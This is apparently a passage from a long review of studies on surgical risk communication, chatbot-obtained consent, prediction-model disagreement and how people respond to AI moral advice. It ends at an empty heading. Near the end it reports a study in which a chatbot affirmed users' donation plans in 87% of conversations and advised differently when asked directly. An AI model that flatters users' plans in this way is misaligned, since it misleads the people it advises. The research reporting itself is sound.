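Hospitals have tried giving surgical patients their own risk estimates, calculated from statistics on past operations. Hladkowicz, Yachnin and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a preoperative personalized risk communication tool*, studied an app called PREDICT at a hospital in Ottawa. Patients typed their medical history into a tablet before seeing the anaesthetist. The app calculated their chances of death and of complications, and how long they would probably stay in hospital. It then printed these estimates, along with the benefits the patient hoped for and some questions to ask.

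The study compared 90 patients who had the usual consultation with 93 who came later and received the printout. After seeing the anaesthetist, patients chose which of five ranges contained their own risk of death, and did the same for complications and length of stay. The later group scored 14.3 percentage points higher on these three questions (plausible range 6.5 to 22), a difference of a little less than half a question. Satisfaction rose slightly and anxiety did not change.

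Hladkowicz and colleagues did not assign patients at random. The average age was 57 in the group before the app was introduced and 64 in the group afterwards, and the share of women fell from 53% to 37%. The researchers adjusted for both, but other differences could remain. The knowledge test also counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the app's estimate. It therefore shows that patients took in what the app told them, but a patient who repeated a wrong estimate would also have been marked correct.

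*Use of the American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement Program* (2019) reports a survey of 150 patients at a clinic for people about to have surgery. The patients guessed their own risks of 12 complications, then read a report from a widely used surgical risk calculator. High-risk patients were three times as likely as low-risk patients to have underestimated their risks. Even so, 71% of the patients said the report made them less anxious, and nearly 90% wanted to see such a report before consenting to surgery in future.

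After reading their reports, 70% said they would consider prehabilitation (getting fitter before an operation), and nearly 40% said they would delay surgery to do it. A personalised figure can therefore change what a patient agrees to even if it never makes her refuse. Suppose the hip patient's risk is 4% and her threshold is 5%, so she would accept the operation today. If two months of exercise would cut the risk to 2%, she might prefer to wait, but she can only make that comparison if she knows both numbers. However, the survey had no comparison group, and many people who say they would exercise never start.

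*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* describes an experiment in which people overestimated risks more with words alone than with words and numbers together, especially when the risks were low. Among people given only words, personalised risks led to less accurate estimates than general ones did. Among those also given numbers, personalising made no difference to accuracy, although the researchers had expected it to help.

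A calculator can also leave out what the patient cares about most. *Effective Communication of Personalized Risks and Patient Preferences During Surgical Informed Consent* (2022) reports interviews with 20 people who had recently had surgery and were shown three ways of drawing their risks. They liked the idea of personal figures but disagreed on which drawing was best. Existing calculators often had no estimate for the things that worried them. This matters for consent because people may give more weight to a complication with a percentage than to one without. A patient who mostly fears losing her independence could spend the whole consultation discussing a 3% chance of infection.

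Chatbots can improve understanding too. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* describes a randomised trial by Aydin and colleagues in which some patients due to have coronary angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) could ask questions of GPT-3, an early language model. These patients understood the risks better than those who had only the usual talk with a doctor, and the two groups were about equally satisfied.

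These studies measured what patients knew, how they felt and sometimes what they expected to do. They don't show that a personalised estimate changed how many patients went ahead with surgery. Most of the Ottawa patients had probably made up their minds, since they were on the surgical list and saw the anaesthetist within a month of the operation. The clearest evidence that forecasts change acceptance is still the hip-replacement experiment by Cornaglia and colleagues, whose participants only imagined needing surgery. A trial would be much more informative if it gave patients their estimates before they agreed to surgery and recorded both their beliefs and their final choices.

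### Consent obtained by a chatbot

People may also judge consent differently when the same information comes from a machine instead of a person. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) tested this with 376 people in the UK. They read a conversation in which Robin, who needs an operation to remove a diseased gallbladder, learns about the risks, benefits and alternatives. GPT-4 wrote the conversation, and everyone read the same one, but some participants thought Robin was talking to the surgeon, some to a junior doctor and some to an AI app called Consent-GPT.

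The researchers registered their predictions in *Consent-GPT S1 UK Sample* (2024) before collecting data. They expected people to consider Robin's consent less valid with the app than with the junior doctor, and to think suing the hospital more justified. Participants rated validity by saying whether the consent was meaningful, whether it was sufficient for the surgeon to go ahead, and whether the surgeon would be acting without Robin's proper permission.

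| | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 97.6% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Would be satisfied with the process in Robin's place | 96.8% | 93.1% | 59.5% |

As predicted, people rated consent obtained through the app as less valid than consent obtained by the junior doctor, but most still thought that Robin had given valid consent. Satisfaction fell much further, and more than a third of those who read about the app said that they would be dissatisfied. Some missed having a person in the room who could read Robin's body language. Evidently, a good number of people accept that consent given through a chatbot is valid but would not want to give their own that way.

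Participants also thought a lawsuit was somewhat more justified when the app, rather than the surgeon, had informed Robin, but what Robin had been told mattered far more. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical rating for suing over a known complication was 20 if the app had mentioned it and 81 if it had not. For the surgeon, the ratings were 10 and 75, so leaving out the risk made about the same difference in both cases.

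Robin had ten minutes in person with the surgeon or the junior doctor on the morning of the operation, but could use the app at home at any time during the two weeks before it. The researchers chose these differences to be realistic. More time to think should make consent better informed, so the app received lower ratings despite an advantage. But we can't tell from this design whether people objected to the AI itself or to the lack of a meeting. A comparison with a video call to a human doctor two weeks before the operation would have helped to separate the two.

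Participants were also judging somebody else's consent, and *Is Consent-GPT valid?* measures public opinion rather than what the law requires. In the researchers' proposal, the AI system would explain the procedure, answer questions and keep a record, while clinicians would still assess competence and voluntariness and remain responsible for the consent. The hospital would then have a transcript showing which risks the patient had read about and how they were worded. Few hospitals have such a record of a ten-minute talk on the morning of surgery.

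## What a bare probability leaves out

A hospital's transcript can show that a patient read the figure 2%, but not that she understood it. Ben-Moshe and colleagues argue that even a correct number is often not enough for informed consent. They imagine that Jack wants a vasectomy, and his doctor tells him there is about a 1% chance that it will fail and his partner, Jill, will become pregnant. It does fail, and during labour Jill asks for an epidural (pain relief injected near the spine) and hears that the chance of permanent injury is about 0.0006%.

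On this view, neither of them knew enough. They had not learned what kind of probability the figure was, how good the evidence for it was, or whether it was a sound guide to their own decision.

### What kind of probability

Frequentists take a probability to be how often something happens in a group of cases, called the reference class. Bayesians take it to be a credence, which is a person's degree of belief or the degree to which the evidence supports a claim. Jack's doctor could mean that about 1% of her own vasectomies have failed, that 1% of all vasectomies in the country over the past ten years have failed, or that she is 1% confident that his will fail.

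The questions Jack should ask depend on what the 1% means. If it is a frequency, he may wonder whether he is younger or more fertile than the men in the group. If it is a credence, he may wonder whether other doctors share it. He might well refuse if he learned that they would put the risk at 3%.

Doctors sometimes have no suitable frequency to report. Another of the imagined patients, Richard, is 66 and considering surgery to rebuild his urethra. He is severely obese and has Crohn's disease, a transplanted kidney and a history of resistant infections. His doctor knows he is unlike the average patient, so she tells him she is 70% confident the surgery will succeed. An equally qualified doctor might give a different number, and neither could fully explain how they reached their number.

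A risk score from an AI model falls somewhere in between. It is based on past patients' records, but those patients usually differ from the current patient in some way, so the model has to extrapolate.

Whether a 2% risk is a frequency or a degree of belief matters less when a patient comes to decide, because she multiplies the harm by 2% either way. The distinction mainly helps her work out what to ask next.

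### How much evidence there is

Jill's 0.0006% comes from a survey of 161,550 epidurals that British hospitals gave to women in labour in one year. One woman suffered a permanent injury. Jack's 1% comes from a study of only 540 women. If the epidural researchers had studied 100 women and happened to include the injured woman, their estimate would have been 1%, more than 1,500 times as high.

Suppose that 2 of the first 10 patients to have a new operation suffered a complication, as did 200 of 1,000 patients who had an older one. Both rates are 20%. To find the range of plausible true rates, a Bayesian starts with a prior, which describes what she believed before seeing the data. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After m complications in n patients, her estimate for the next patient is

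(m + 1) / (n + 2).

She can also calculate an interval that has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. The last three rows of the table use Ben-Moshe and colleagues' example of different evidence leading to the same estimate.

| Complications | Observed rate | Estimate for the next patient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 | 20% | 25% | 6% to 52% |
| 200 in 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 18% to 23% |
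| 0 in 48 | 0% | 2% | 0.05% to 7.3% |
| 1 in 98 | 1% | 2% | 0.2% to 5.5% |
| 3 in 198 | 1.5% | 2% | 0.6% to 4.3% |

The hip patient accepts any risk below 5%. If her 2% estimate came from 48 patients with no complications, there would be about an 8% chance that the true rate was above 5%. If it came from 198 patients with three complications, that chance would be about 1%.

It is less obvious that this should change her decision, because her rule depends only on the average of the plausible risks, which is 2% in both cases. If she has to decide today, she should accept either way. But when the evidence is thin, she has more to gain from getting a second opinion or waiting for a larger study. She may also dislike ambiguity for its own sake, as Ellsberg's players did.

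Accounting for uncertainty can also change the risk estimate. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The standard calculation gives him a risk of 5.1%. Averaging over the other plausible versions of the same model gives 4.7%, so by his own rule he should not have the biopsy.

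Most risk tools show only a single figure. A model that Riley and colleagues built from the records of just 500 heart attack patients gave one person a 24% risk of dying within 30 days, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%.

People who are given an interval may still misunderstand it. Medical researchers usually use confidence intervals, and the one for Jill's epidural runs from 0 to 3.4 injuries per 100,000. In a survey that Ben-Moshe and colleagues cite, 70 of 118 researchers wrongly agreed that a 95% confidence interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. That is true of the Bayesian intervals in the table, but the 95% in a confidence interval is how often the method produces an interval containing the true value over many studies. Ben-Moshe and colleagues suggest that doctors could describe the evidence in words, for example as a small amount of high-quality data.

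### When a true figure is a bad guide

Jack later develops kidney stones. His specialist offers open surgery or a minimally invasive operation, quotes the success rates in the first row below, and explains that they are frequencies from a well-designed study of more than 400 people.

| Patients | Open surgery | Minimally invasive surgery |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 83% |
| Small stones | 92% | 87% |
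| Large stones | 71% | 69% |

Jack chooses the minimally invasive operation. He does not know that open surgery works better for both small and large stones. Open surgery looks worse overall because nearly everyone who had it had large stones, which are harder to treat. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The specialist knows about it but doesn't tell Jack, because he earns more from the minimally invasive operation.

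Everything Jack was told was true, and he knew what the figures meant and how good the evidence was. He still formed a false belief about which operation was more likely to work for him. He needed to know what would happen to him if he had each operation, but instead he learned how well two different groups of people had done.

An AI model can mislead in the same way without anyone being dishonest. Surgeons choose whom to operate on, and the records do not always include their reasons. If they have mostly done hip replacements on patients who seemed robust, a model trained on those operations may understate the risk for a frail patient with similar blood tests. Ben-Moshe and colleagues ask that doctors have no reason to think a figure is a poor guide, and that they tell the patient they have none. They do not expect doctors to know every cause.

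### One person in many groups

Stone size divides patients into two groups, but each patient also belongs to many other groups, and each group can have its own rate. The reference class problem is how to decide which group's rate should apply to an individual. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every main interpretation of probability has its own version of this problem, though philosophers usually treat it as a problem for frequentists. A doctor who reports a credence, for example, still has to decide which past patients to compare Richard with.

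In a hypothetical set of records for 1,000 patients who had the same operation, the complication rate was 15% for the 500 over 70 and 5% for the 500 younger ones. It was also 16% for the 500 with an abnormal blood test and 4% for the 500 with a normal one. The next patient is over 70 and has a normal blood test. A model that uses only age gives her a 15% risk and a model that uses only the blood test gives her 4%, although both are perfectly calibrated on these records.

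Using both facts makes the comparison group more like her but also smaller, and a group that matched her in every respect would contain nobody else. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were over 70 with a normal test, and one of them had a complication, the rate would be 5%, but with a uniform prior the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 24%.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses this problem to criticise the common claim about fairness that if a risk score is calibrated within each racial group, a given score means the same thing for people of every race. Hu argues that each person also belongs to other groups, in which the score may be badly calibrated. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because for any other model one could form a group from just the people it got wrong.

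Nobody can identify that last group until the outcomes are known, so it is not a fair test of a model. Developers can still check the model on many large groups they can identify beforehand, such as women over 70 with diabetes. These checks would make a score more trustworthy, but would not show which of those groups should guide a decision about one woman.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that this is a real problem. It treats a probability as the prediction of a particular method, so 15% and 4% are not competing guesses at one hidden number. People can choose a method designed to be calibrated for the groups they care about. This may well resolve the question of which risk is the true one. But if the woman would accept the operation only at a risk below 10%, the 4% figure would still lead her to accept it and the 15% figure to refuse.

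### Good models that disagree

Models can disagree about a person even when they use the same facts. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, then applied them all to the same 100 patients. Every model used the same six predictors, but the models differed in their algorithm, choices such as how to handle missing data, whether the training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö, and which patients the random samples included.

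When only the random sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, the average span was 46 points with 400 patients and still 39 with 10,000. At the usual 10% threshold, about 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about what to do for a typical patient. An interval that reflects only the sample size can therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

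The models were good on average, but some were badly calibrated or useless for decisions, so the 39 points probably overstate the disagreement among models that a careful hospital would consider. But Barreñada and colleagues used the same six predictors throughout, and varying them would have increased the disagreement.

*The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* compared models that were closer in quality. It tested versions of QRISK, a tool that estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, on 3.8 million patients in England. For women whose risk was 9% to 10% in one version, the middle 95% of another version's estimates ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* gives 10% as the risk at which a family doctor might consider prescribing a statin, so the choice of version could determine whether a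 woman is offered one.

The versions had nearly the same scores on standard performance measures. Yet the largest source of disagreement was whether a model accounted for the steady fall in cardiovascular disease over the years. A model that ignores this trend is out of date, so some of the disagreement was an error that developers could fix.

Chance can also make models disagree. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained sets of 50 models to read medical images. The models in each set differed only in the random starting values of their final layer, and statistical tests almost never found a difference in their accuracy. The share of images that received conflicting diagnoses ranged from 1.2% in one set for blood cells to 50% in one set for breast ultrasound. An image counted as conflicting if even one of the 50 models differed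 from the rest, so a conflict did not mean that the models were evenly split. More accurate models also conflicted less.

Genetic risk scores for heart disease vary more. Penn Medicine's *Study highlights inconsistencies of genetic markers for predicting heart disease* (2024) reports that 46 of 48 scores performed similarly across a population, but 20% of people were in the top 5% for risk on at least one score and in the bottom 5% on another. The test of similarity was loose. An earlier version of the study, *Population Performance and Individual Agreement of Coronary Artery Disease Polygenic Risk Scores* by Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues, compared the scores after adding age and sex, which can make weak and strong scores look alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.35 among all 48 scores and 0.73 among the five that passed a stricter test of similarity.

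*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that a set of similarly accurate models of reoffending all gave the same prediction in nearly 70% of cases. The predictions differed mostly for people close to the cutoff, where a small difference in estimated risk can change the result. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, give the example of a patient with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Three models with the same discrimination score put the patient's risk at 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, on either side of the usual 2% threshold.

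More data can settle many disagreements between models. Suppose one model gives 1,000 patients an average complication risk of 2% and another gives the same patients 6%. If about 20 patients have the complication, the second model is wrong about that group, and its developers can correct it. Repeated corrections bring the models' estimates closer together for most people. But they cannot settle a disagreement about one patient's risk, because that patient either has the complication or does not.

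Barreñada and colleagues still think doctors should use such models. A good model can improve results across thousands of patients, even if an equally good one would have led to different treatment for some of them. But they point out that a model's estimate describes a group of people with the same predictor values, so it is not truly personal.

When a screen shows a patient "Your risk: 2.3%", the figure is one model's estimate for people who share her age, blood tests and history, based on certain hospitals' records. Another reasonable model might give 5%. She can easily mistake the figure for a measurement of her, like her blood pressure. She might have asked a surgeon how he arrived at "about 2%", but because 2.3% looks more exact, she may think there is nothing to ask.

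### How much does a patient have to understand?

If consent requires patients to understand all this, hardly anyone has ever properly consented to surgery. Ben-Moshe and colleagues largely accept this, saying that people typically do not give informed consent, despite appearances. But they do not conclude that consent can be genuine without being informed, or that doctors should stop asking for it.

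This is hard to accept because it seems to imply that careful surgeons seriously wrong their patients every day. Ben-Moshe and colleagues soften their position by saying that patients do not need perfect understanding and that a doctor meets her obligation through an honest dialogue. But then a doctor could meet her obligation while her patient still failed to understand. Ben-Moshe and colleagues need to say whether she may then operate, and the natural answer is that she may.

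In *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice*, Chwang argues for a less demanding alternative, under which consent can be valid without a piece of information if that information could not affect the patient's decision. He draws on *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 American case about a young man who agreed to back surgery without hearing of some of its main risks. The court ruled that doctors must disclose the risks that might affect the decision. Chwang distinguishes such information from what a patient would merely like to know. Someone who needs an amputation to survive will want to know whether it will hurt, and the doctor should tell him, but his consent would be valid without the answer if it could not have changed his mind.

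Chwang's standard gives different results for Jack and Jill. Jill's risk is only 0.0034% even at the top of its confidence interval. If she would accept anything below 0.1%, the quality of the evidence cannot change her choice, and her consent is valid even if she isn't told about it. Jack might refuse at 3%, so he needs to know whether other experts would give that figure. He also needs the success rates by stone size, which reverse the ranking of the two operations. But a doctor often does not know a patient's threshold and so cannot tell what would change her mind. Chwang admits his standard may be hard to apply.

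Some philosophers question whether valid consent requires this much understanding. Ben-Moshe and colleagues cite Miller and Wertheimer, who propose a "fair transaction" model in which valid consent depends mainly on whether the doctor has treated the patient fairly. On that view, the kidney specialist wronged Jack by exploiting his ignorance, while an honest doctor whose patient misunderstood a confidence interval may have done nothing wrong.

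Doctors could also give the details on request, which is close to what Ben-Moshe and colleagues propose in practice. The doctor first asks whether the patient wants to hear about the risks, then describes the most important ones and asks whether she wants the probabilities. If she does, the doctor explains what each figure means, describes the evidence and any doubts about its relevance, and checks that she has understood. She can decline at any stage, as long as she knows what she is giving up. Doctors would need much more training in statistics, or help from specialists who could advise patients.

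Riley and colleagues also advise against showing every patient the uncertainty in an estimate, but they want it to be available to anyone who asks. A member of one of their patient groups recalled a consultant's "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it could have been, since knowing the uncertainty might have led to different treatment. The same person accepted that some families would not want to know, and that the uncertainty might not matter if only one treatment was available.

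Disclosure on request works badly for patients who do not know what to ask. If Jack had never heard of Simpson's paradox, he could not have asked about it, and people who know little about statistics are the most likely to take a precise figure at face value. A doctor should volunteer any fact she knows would probably reverse the patient's choice, such as the success rates by stone size, but she can wait for Jill to ask before giving the sample size behind the 0.0006% figure.

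## How people respond to AI moral advice and to AI predictions of their own choices

A patient who does not know what to ask about a risk estimate may ask a chatbot the simpler question of whether to have the operation. The chatbot can recommend an option without giving a probability. AI systems can also predict what she will decide. Neither a recommendation nor a prediction has to include any new fact about the operation, so either could change her decision without correcting her beliefs about the risk.

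### Advice with and without an argument

In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) asked people to imagine a conflict between loyalty to a friend and duty towards a stranger, such as choosing which of the two to hire. An algorithm's advice about whether it was acceptable to favour the friend influenced people about as much as a human adviser's did. People ignored advice from a human convict, but the algorithm's advice influenced them even when the researchers said that the algorithm imitated convicted criminals.

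In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), the same three researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers then showed one of these answers to each person judging a trolley dilemma. In the footbridge case, most people's judgment of whether it was right to push the man matched the answer they had seen. Yet 80% thought they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

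A chatbot's influence might come from the arguments it gives for its advice. The group tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), using answers from 1,269 people about the footbridge case. Each person read advice for or against pushing the man. Half of the versions included an argument, and the researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor". The table gives the share who then judged it right to push.

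| Source and form of the advice | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% |

Neither the argument nor the source made a statistically significant difference. This study had no group without advice, but in Shou and colleagues' study only 24% of participants favoured pushing when nobody advised them. If this study's participants started with similar views, the advice against pushing changed little and the advice to push changed the judgment of about half of those who read it.

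This large effect may be overstated. Krügel and colleagues counted only people who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice, which 41% could do in the 2023 experiment. Someone who barely read the advice could not have followed it, so the effect on distracted users is probably smaller. People who had followed the advice may also have remembered it better.

Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, found a different result with nine dilemmas about sacrificing people. Advice to respect the rule against killing shifted people's decisions, but advice to save the greater number had little effect. AI and human advice were about equally influential in all four studies. In one of them, people made a decision before they received the advice, and many changed their minds when it opposed their first choice.

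Krügel and colleagues think that people follow moral advice because a dilemma is unpleasant and any recommendation offers a way out, and that people find reasons for their judgment afterwards. As evidence, they note that people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority lower than the moral adviser's but rated its advice as more plausible, although the wording was the same. A simpler explanation is that these ratings came only from people who followed the advice. Someone who thinks little of ChatGPT will follow its advice mainly when it seems plausible, whereas someone who respects a moral adviser may follow less plausible advice.

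### When reasons matter

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used dilemmas more ordinary than whether to push a man off a bridge. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that they could get $300 for it online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

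In the first study, 189 people read advice that the researchers credited to GPT-4o or to a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers than those who read altruistic advice, regardless of the credited source. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than GPT-4o, but they did not follow the philosopher's advice more.

In the second study, 490 people first tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to give half of them useless advice. For example, one participant who asked about lazy teammates was told to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People given useless advice trusted the chatbot much less than those given good advice, but its later advice about a moral dilemma influenced both groups equally, apparently because they judged that advice without regard to the chatbot's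 record.

The third study, with 663 people, tested whether the reasons given with the advice had persuaded people. Everyone received a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group also read sensible reasons, such as the usefulness of another $100. A second group read only a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third group read absurd reasons about how the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200.

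Sensible reasons persuaded people no more than the restatement did. Answers moved about 7 points towards the selfish option after the recommendation with no reasons, and about 7 points away from it after the absurd reasons. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it, but absurd reasons clearly made the advice less persuasive. The researchers conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it "seems good enough" and check it only for obvious faults.

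Deference may not be the only explanation, though. The version without reasons still mentioned that the laptop would sell for $300 instead of $200. That is an obvious reason to break the promise, so explaining it may have added little. The argument for pushing in the footbridge case, that five people will live, is also obvious. These experiments suggest that an argument adds little when people can easily supply it themselves.

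However, the bare recommendation also moved people who already knew all the facts. The version with sensible reasons included a prediction that the uncle would probably understand, which could have changed people's beliefs about the harm, but the bare version did not. Ratings on a scale can't show whether people who moved after reading the bare version came to give the money more weight, or kept their own weights and took the recommendation as a sign that the selfish option was right, as they might trust a wiser friend.

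Reasons did seem to matter in an experiment on conformity with 165 people in Russia. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted a method from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had actors give the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. Participants judged 18 moral dilemmas. One group heard answers from six actors on a video call. The other groups heard answers from what they thought was an AI system, but was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. Some of these groups also heard a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or supposed AI favoured an answer that most people would reject.

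A lower score on the researchers' index means more conformity. The group that heard the six actors scored 1.12, the group that heard the AI voice give reasons scored 1.23, and the group that heard it give only answers scored 1.56. On this index, the AI voice with reasons influenced people nearly as much as the six actors did. The index is hard to interpret because the paper derives its reference answers from a control group whose answers the script was supposed to oppose. The paper also compares the three kinds of influence only with one another, not with no influence.

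If the difference between the two AI groups is real, it may be because the advice was strange. An answer that most people would reject looks like a mistake when it comes without a reason, and adding a sentence about ethical principles may make it seem good enough. People don't need that kind of justification to accept advice to take an extra $100.

### Distrusted but followed

People often say they do not want moral advice from AI. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed 642 people dilemmas from a *New York Times* ethics column. Of those asked before reading any advice, 72.6% said they would rather hear from a human expert than from an AI system such as ChatGPT. Among people who read both the columnist's advice and GPT-4's, 53.2% preferred the columnist's when the sources were labelled, and 46.3% did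 when they were not. The first group said whose advice they wanted, while the others said which advice was more useful, so the different questions may explain some of the drop.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but they still moved their judgments towards the AI advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules. Wolff's participants also responded more to advice based on duties and rules. Myers and Everett (2025) suggest part of the reason in their title, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*.

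People's reports of their own reactions are weak evidence of whether AI advice influenced them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, people with a robot adviser often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But Krügel and colleagues' participants denied that the advice they received had changed their judgment, although a comparison between groups showed that it had.

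Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies of 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

### A real donation

In most of these experiments, people judged imaginary cases and lost nothing by agreeing with the adviser. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which studied reliance on AI advisers in personal dilemmas, also used only hypothetical tasks in the part where people could ask an AI for help. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used real money and live conversations, and found no effect on what people did.

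Participants in one study were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. The winner's decision would be carried out. One group first discussed the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant who acted as an adviser, and a third had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

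| | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from ChatGPT | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Advice from a person | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| No advice | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although participants rated the chatbot as more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, with gaps of more than 0.9 standard deviations. The chatbot also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, and more often shared facts about the charity and gave reasons for its suggestions.

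This is strong evidence that people can admire an AI adviser without doing anything differently, but weaker evidence that the advice had no effect. The published figures imply that the ChatGPT group gave between about £10 less and £1 more than the group without advice (95% confidence interval). The chats almost certainly did not raise donations much, but they could have lowered them by a third.

Maier and colleagues also let the advisers recommend any choice, whereas the earlier experiments assigned people to advice in one direction or the other. The chatbot affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and both almost never challenged it outright. If someone plans to give £20, being told that this is a thoughtful choice gives them no reason to change it. Participants' donations closely followed the preferences they had stated before the chat.

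When the researchers put the donation decision to the chatbot directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversations with users, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A developer who tested the model only with direct questions would have badly misjudged the advice that users received.

Those suggestions were still higher than the average donation. If the people who received them were typical, many heard an argument for giving more and did not act on it. But the chatbot suggested an amount in only about two-thirds of conversations, and it may have done so mainly with people who already planned to be generous.

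AI advice can influence people even when real money is at stake. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues (2024) in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest in a paid task, whether it came from AI or from a person. Dishonesty usually earns more money in such tasks, so the advice and the money favour the same choice, whereas following advice to donate to charity means giving up money. Advice may work best when it gives people permission to do what they were already tempted to do. Landes and colleagues' second study fits this pattern, since selfish advice changed answers by 22 points on average and altruistic advice by 15.

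Their participants also judged only what someone *should* do. A woman might accept a chatbot's argument that she should give £60 and still give £20. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers could repeat the donation experiment with the chatbot instructed to recommend £10 to some people and £70 to others. If donations followed the recommendations, the agreeable advice would explain Maier and colleagues' result. If they did not, the results from imaginary dilemmas would seem a poor guide to behaviour.

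### A forecast of one's own generosity

An AI system can also forecast what its user is about to do, without recommending anything. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, tested whether such forecasts change people's decisions. They had 754 people play the dictator game with strangers, and trained a model on about 15,700 earlier decisions. The model used a player's age, income, religion and similar facts to predict whether she would share up to 50, 51 to 100, or more than 100 of her 200 points (worth £2). Some players saw their prediction just before deciding.

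Players who saw no prediction sent 35.8% of their points on average, while those who saw one directly from the AI tool sent 31.5%, a difference worth about 9 pence. Seeing a prediction did not make players significantly more likely to fall outside the predicted range. The clearest change was among players who stayed within the range, where those who had seen a prediction sent about 5 percentage points less. That comparison is less reliable than the overall one, because seeing a prediction may affect who stays within the range.

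The researchers had expected players to move away from the forecast because of reactance, which is the urge to resist when one's freedom seems under threat. In their model, a player who sends a share x after seeing a forecast f has a total satisfaction of

u(x) − αx + v(P),

where u(x) is her satisfaction from giving, αx is what the gift costs her, and v(P) is the value to her of believing that she is free. P is the probability she gives to being free after she has seen both the forecast and her own choice. Without a forecast, P does not depend on x, so she chooses x by weighing only the first two terms. If she then sees a forecast of exactly that choice, sticking to it would make her look predictable. By sending a little more or a little less, she can go on thinking of herself as free.

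To test this, the researchers gave players a questionnaire on how strongly they usually resist pressure. Among those who scored above the median, players who saw the AI tool's prediction went about 3.6 percentage points further below their predicted range than players who did not. The other players showed no significant effect of this kind. This supports the reactance account, but the researchers did not report directly testing whether the two groups differed, and players answered the questionnaire only after the game.

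The model also does not explain why players gave less, since giving more would also have defied the forecast. Perhaps defiance gave players an excuse to keep money, as uncertainty does in other dictator games.

Another result suggests that the forecast itself may not be responsible for the drop. Some players learned that a human expert had tried the tool, found it unhelpful and decided not to show them its prediction. They sent about 6.7 percentage points less than players in the ordinary group without predictions, a drop at least as large as the one among players who saw a forecast. The researchers suggest that these players sent less in response to being treated unkindly. If so, they penalized the stranger, who had not withheld anything.

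The tool was not very good, either. The researchers told everyone that it was 85.1% more accurate than a random guess, because it was right 61.7% of the time and guessing among three ranges is right 33.3% of the time:

61.7 / 33.3 − 1 ≈ 0.85.

A player could easily have taken this to mean that the tool was right 85% of the time. But about 70% of the earlier decisions fell in the middle range, so always guessing that range would have been more accurate than using the tool. A player who understood how the tool performed had little reason to feel that it could predict her choices. A better model might provoke stronger reactions, as the researchers expect.

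### Two boxes and a guaranteed dollar

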